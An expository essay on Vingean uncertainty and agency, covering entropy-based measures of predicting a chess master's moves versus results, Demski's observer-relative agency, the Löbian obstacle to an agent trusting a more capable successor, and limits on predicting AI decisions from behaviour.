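A novice is watching a chess master play a much weaker opponent. On the master's turn, about thirty moves seem equally likely to her, yet she is 99 per cent sure he will win. Kosoy's evaluator judges an agent by reasoning about its program, but the novice knows nothing about how the master thinks. Most of what she can predict about him concerns results.

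We can measure both of her uncertainties in bits. If an event had probability p, learning that it has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits of information. That is 1 bit for an event with an even chance and 3 bits for one with a chance of one in eight. The entropy of a forecast is the average number of bits that the forecaster expects to learn from the outcome:

H = Σ p × log₂(1/p).

Each of thirty equally likely moves would give log₂ 30 bits, so her forecast of the next move has an entropy of about 4.9 bits. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask to find out the move. A win would give her only log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, while any other result would give her log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. The entropy of her forecast of the result is therefore

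0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits.

She is about sixty times as uncertain about the master's next move as about whether he will win.

### Vinge's unwritten story

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this limit when he tried to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. In his account, quoted in the online encyclopaedia Arbital's entry *Vingean uncertainty*, the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that nobody can extrapolate what will happen after such minds exist.

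In *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky argues that a chess novice cannot predict a master's every move. If she could, she could play those moves herself and would be at least as strong as he is. She would have to be stronger, because she would also need to foresee his mistakes. But Yudkowsky rejects Vinge's more general pessimism about predicting smarter agents, because the novice can still predict that the master will win.

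The argument rules out predicting moves in every position, but the novice could still predict a game she has memorised, just as Lloyd's wife could predict his lunch from habit. It also assumes she has no machine to help her. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that a person with pencil and paper could work through the calculations of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov. This is true, but it would take far too long to be useful during a game.

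The limit also depends on the domain. A careful child knows the best moves in noughts and crosses, so no opponent can surprise her with a better one. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, adds that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't knock the board over.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than some ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so in any position he would predict the same move for both. His belief affects only his forecast of the result when the two play each other.

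### Skill and noise

If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, Yudkowsky can give each a probability of 1/37 and be perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 37 will happen. He can improve this forecast slightly by giving obviously bad moves a lower probability. He then imagines a computer that picks each move at random, using the probabilities in his forecast for Kasparov. In every position, he makes the same forecast for this randomised player as for Kasparov, even though he could easily beat the randomised player and Kasparov would easily beat him.

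A large difference between the two entropies therefore doesn't identify a good player. If the novice is 99 per cent sure that a randomised player will lose, her uncertainty is again 4.9 bits about its move and 0.08 bits about the result. To tell the players apart, she has to consider which result she expects and whether the player wants it. Sometimes she could recognise skill without knowing the final goal. Arbital's example is an alien machine with superconducting cables. Someone could recognise that the cables were an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

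The novice also interprets an unexpected move differently depending on which player makes it. Suppose she thinks that a quiet move gives the master a 60 per cent chance of winning and that sacrificing his queen gives him 10 per cent. If he sacrifices the queen, he must have judged it better than every other move, so she raises her estimate of his chances after the sacrifice well above 10 per cent. If the randomised player makes the same sacrifice, she concludes that it happened to draw a bad move.

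A simpler case shows that an observer can make the same forecast of two agents' actions but different forecasts of their success. A safe has ten switches, each matched to a different, very distant digit of π. It opens only if every switch is up where its digit is odd and down where its digit is even. One agent has calculated the digits, and another tosses a coin for each switch. An observer who knows this but can't calculate the digits gives each switch an even chance of being up, so she has 10 bits of uncertainty about either agent's settings. She still expects the first agent to open the safe, and she gives the coin tosser a 1 in 1,024 chance.

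Her probabilities for the separate switches don't capture her belief that the first agent's settings will match the digits. If she later gains enough computing power to find the digits, her uncertainty about that agent disappears, because it was logical, but her uncertainty about the coin tosser stays at 10 bits.

Chess is a harder case because anyone who sees a complete game can check who won. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could trace every possible game, so if she gave each of the master's moves a probability of 1/30, she would have to expect him to do as badly as a player who moves at random. Yudkowsky explains that his forecast for Kasparov's moves can conflict with his forecast for the result only because he isn't logically omniscient.

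One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objects that a pinball is predictable in the same way, though gravity isn't intelligent. Nobody can calculate the ball's path through the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. Another reader replies that the probability of every bounce is enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win a chess game requires knowing not only the probability of every move but also that he is trying to win.

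This answer suggests a way to measure what the observer sees. We can divide the agent's chance of success by that of a randomised copy, which draws each action from the observer's forecast, and take the base-2 logarithm. The agent that knows the digits scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the master wins 99 games in 100 and his randomised copy would win one, he scores log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits. The coin tosser and the pinball score zero because their copies do just as well. A program that plays pseudo-random chess also scores zero, even though its moves are very hard to predict.

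A thermostat is a harder case. Another reader points out that if he sets one to 20 degrees, he can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. He thinks all control systems are like this and sees nothing mysterious in it. Heating that came on at random would not keep the room at 20 degrees, so the thermostat gets a positive score. But an observer could easily predict the heating if she had a thermometer, so she lacks information rather than computing power. In Yudkowsky's similar example, a friend drives a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger does not know, and a map would let her predict most of the turns. The novice at the chess game, by contrast, can already see the whole board and mainly lacks computation.

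### From the weaker observer to the stronger one

Demski defines one sense of the word "agent" by the gap between predicting actions and predicting their results, and calls it Vingean agency. He imagines an observer, Bob, and an agent, Alice, and varies how much each knows.

At one extreme, Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and more. He can't predict what she will do, but he expects it to work at least as well as the best plan he can think of. If he knows she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. He has little need to track her beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. If he assigns a probability of 0.6 to the cheese being on the left, his best estimate of her probability is also 0.6, though she may already know whether it is.

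At the other extreme, Alice is so simple that Bob can predict everything she does. He no longer needs to mention her goals, and her Vingean agency disappears. This can happen without any change in Alice if Bob learns more or calculates faster.

Between these extremes, Alice and Bob each know something that the other doesn't. Suppose Alice saw someone put cheese in the left-hand cupboard, and only Bob saw that person move it to the right-hand one. Bob should predict that Alice will go to the left-hand cupboard, but he can do this only if he tracks her beliefs separately from his own. A participant in the discussion of Demski's idea adds that such differences in knowledge can matter even when the agent is extremely intelligent, because an AI system that had never received any information from outside would have trouble working out certain facts about the world that people know.

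The standard theorems that justify expected utility, such as Leonard Savage's, start from a complete list of the agent's choices, including choices it will never face, and derive beliefs and preferences that fit the list. This is the point of view of an observer who can predict everything. Demski worries that a theory of agency built from this point of view leaves out something that only an observer with limits can see.

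Another participant sees no problem here. Anyone can predict that a helium balloon will rise by using the densities of the gases, and density is still a good concept even though someone with enough computing power could get the same answer from the motion of every molecule. Demski replies that he is concerned with how agency relates to other concepts. A physicist who left out uncertainty altogether could not connect the temperature of a balloon with the motion of its atoms, and Demski thinks expected utility theory is similarly disconnected from what makes agents effective.

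The same participants disagree about whether Bob needs a record of Alice's beliefs when she knows more than he does. Suppose Alice has just invented general relativity, and Bob, a mediocre physicist, knows only that she believes time and space are relative. He can't use this belief to predict anything, so he has to keep using Newton's physics. Demski answers that Bob can believe the same sentence without understanding it. But he admits a possible exception. If Alice starts writing unfamiliar mathematics on a whiteboard, Bob may have to predict her next symbol from her habits, because his own beliefs about mathematics don't help him.

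Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, treats optimization as a type of Vingean agency and adds the idea of endorsement. An observer endorses a process if she would accept its conclusions as her own once she knew them. The novice endorses the master's judgement of chess moves, because if someone told her his choice, she would play it in his place. She wouldn't play the randomised player's choice. Endorsing the master's judgement doesn't commit her to his goals, and if she were his opponent, she would still want him to lose.

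### Approving a more capable successor

An agent with limited computation can expect its own later choices to succeed without knowing what they will be. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city without planning every step, because she trusts herself to work out the rest. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* describes a chess player who decides to think for another minute. She can't know what she will think, or she wouldn't need the minute, but she has to expect the thinking to help her win.

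The difficulty is greater if the agent is about to improve itself or build a more capable successor. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how the agent could reason reliably about such a successor. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so the agent has to reason more abstractly. Fallenstein and Soares argue that expected utility theory doesn't capture this kind of reasoning. Demski and Garrabrant explain that for a logically omniscient agent, trusting its future self to choose rationally is the same as predicting its choice.

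Fallenstein and Soares therefore review work on agents that use formal proofs. Suppose an agent will switch on a successor only if it can prove that the result is safe. It can't go through the successor's actions one by one, so it tries to prove the general claim

for every action b, if the successor takes b, then b is safe.

The claim mentions the successor's actions only through the variable b, so the agent could prove it without knowing any particular action. Suppose also that the successor takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. The agent then needs to show that

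for every action b, if the successor's system proves that b is safe, then b is safe.

This means that the successor's system is sound, at least on questions of safety. If the agent and its successor use the same system, then by Löb's theorem the agent can prove this only for actions it can already prove safe, which defeats the purpose of delegating. To prove it for every action, the system would have to prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

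*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* reports a general result by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that an agent can formally trust only a successor with a strictly weaker system of reasoning. *A Simple Model of the Loebstacle* mentions one workaround, a descending chain of systems in which each proves that the next is consistent. A chain of 100 systems allows at most 99 handovers from an agent to its successor. The later agents would have weaker axioms but would not necessarily be less capable, since a successor that ran a million times faster could find many proofs its predecessor never reached.

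*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent believe its logic is sound, but hold that belief outside the logic. The agent has to believe this anyway if it acts on its own proofs, and it could then accept a proof in the same logic from anyone. A critic replies that this covers agents that use only the logic. If a successor also acts on its belief that the logic is sound, the first agent has no similar guarantee for that part of the successor's reasoning.

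Researchers have made some progress with computer-checked proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a principle that lets an outer proof system trust an inner copy, but this requires an extra mathematical assumption that the inner copy can't use again. They extended the principle to allow repeated reasoning of this kind about a system that replaces itself with new versions. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that every self-modification should carry a proof, which would make it possible to prove properties of a system that keeps changing.

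An agent that trusts its later selves without a reason runs into what Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, and any day will do. Each day it trusts that it will press the button later, so it never does. They add that existing results on Vingean reflection cover only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any outcome above a threshold.

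The novice can trust the master to win because of his record in past games, without a proof that he reasons soundly. A logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs in a similar way. But an agent that builds a new kind of successor has no such record, and it can't safely wait to collect one if a single bad decision could be fatal.

### A quality that depends on the observer

Demski thinks all agency may be Vingean agency from some point of view. He knows how ants find the food in his house, so for him they have very little Vingean agency. But he can easily imagine not knowing, and in practice he usually just assumes the ants will find the food, because this takes less thought.

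One reason to accept such a view is that calling something an agent may be mainly a way to predict it. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) describes the stance as understanding behaviour by assuming that the agent chose it according to its beliefs and desires, even if the agent is unaware of those reasons. Whether this is the best method available depends on what else the observer could do, and it may add nothing for someone who can calculate every move.

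A property can depend on the observer and still be a matter of fact. Whether a shelf is within reach depends on who is reaching, but it isn't a matter of opinion. It is also a fact that an observer with one second of computing time can predict that a certain program will win but not which moves it will make.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that agency is relative for other reasons. To decide whether a system is an agent, someone has to choose where its boundary lies, which variables count as causes, what counts as pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper claims that in some cases two plausible choices of variables give opposite answers. This kind of relativity does not depend on computing power.

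The main objection is that the score doesn't measure how well an agent does, because it also depends on the observer's computing power. If the novice buys a faster computer and can then predict all the chess master's moves, his score falls to zero, although he wins as often as before. A perfect player would also score zero for anyone who could work out perfect play and knew how the player chose between equally good moves.

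The score also depends on the observer, so two observers can rank the same agents in opposite orders without either making a mistake. Suppose one agent opens the safe with the digits of π, and another opens a similar safe whose settings depend on the prime factors of large numbers. An observer who can calculate the digits but can't factor the numbers gives the first agent zero bits and the second 10. An observer who can factor the numbers but can't calculate the digits gives the first agent 10 bits and the second zero.

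We could reduce this dependence by choosing a standard observer, or by recording how much computation an observer needs before the agent's score falls to zero. We would still have to choose the standard observer's methods and starting knowledge, and the example of the two safes shows that this choice can change the ranking. Kosoy's depth of analysis doesn't depend on the observer, but unlike this score, it can be large for a program that plays pseudo-random chess.

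How serious the objection is depends on how the score is used. When an agent is deciding whether to trust its successor, it is the only relevant observer, so it doesn't matter if others would judge the successor differently. But the score's dependence on the observer is a defect for someone who wants to compare the abilities of many agents.

### When the observer lacks information

An observer with unlimited computing power may still be unable to predict an agent if she doesn't know what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an AI system that always takes the decision with the best expected result according to its own model of the world. The observer knows the system's goal and the effects of each decision in one environment, which the system's model predicts correctly. She wants to know which decisions she can rule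 out in a new environment.

In one example, the system chooses between two treatments whose effect may depend on the patient's blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that agree on everything the observer could see in the original environment, where the first treatment works for 40 per cent of patients and the second for 60 per cent. If all patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level, the models give different chances of success.

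| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The system will choose the second treatment if it has model A and the first if it has model B. The observer can't find out which model it has by calculating further from the same data. She can work out only that the system rates the second treatment somewhere between 0.4 worse and 0.8 better than the first. She could rule out a treatment only if this whole range lay on one side of zero. If she and the system know only that something about blood pressure has changed, the range becomes as wide as possible and she can't rule out any decision.

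She can't count on the system's success either. If it has model A but model B is true, it will choose the second treatment and succeed with 40 per cent of patients, when it could have succeeded with 80. The novice avoids this problem because the rules of chess stay the same from one game to the next.

Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can narrow the range if she also has data from other environments in which the system's model is accurate. Watching an agent pursue many different goals can help too. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that if an agent does well enough at a wide variety of long tasks, anyone who knows its policy can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment. The proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the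 result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the reconstructed model is less accurate for those that act randomly.
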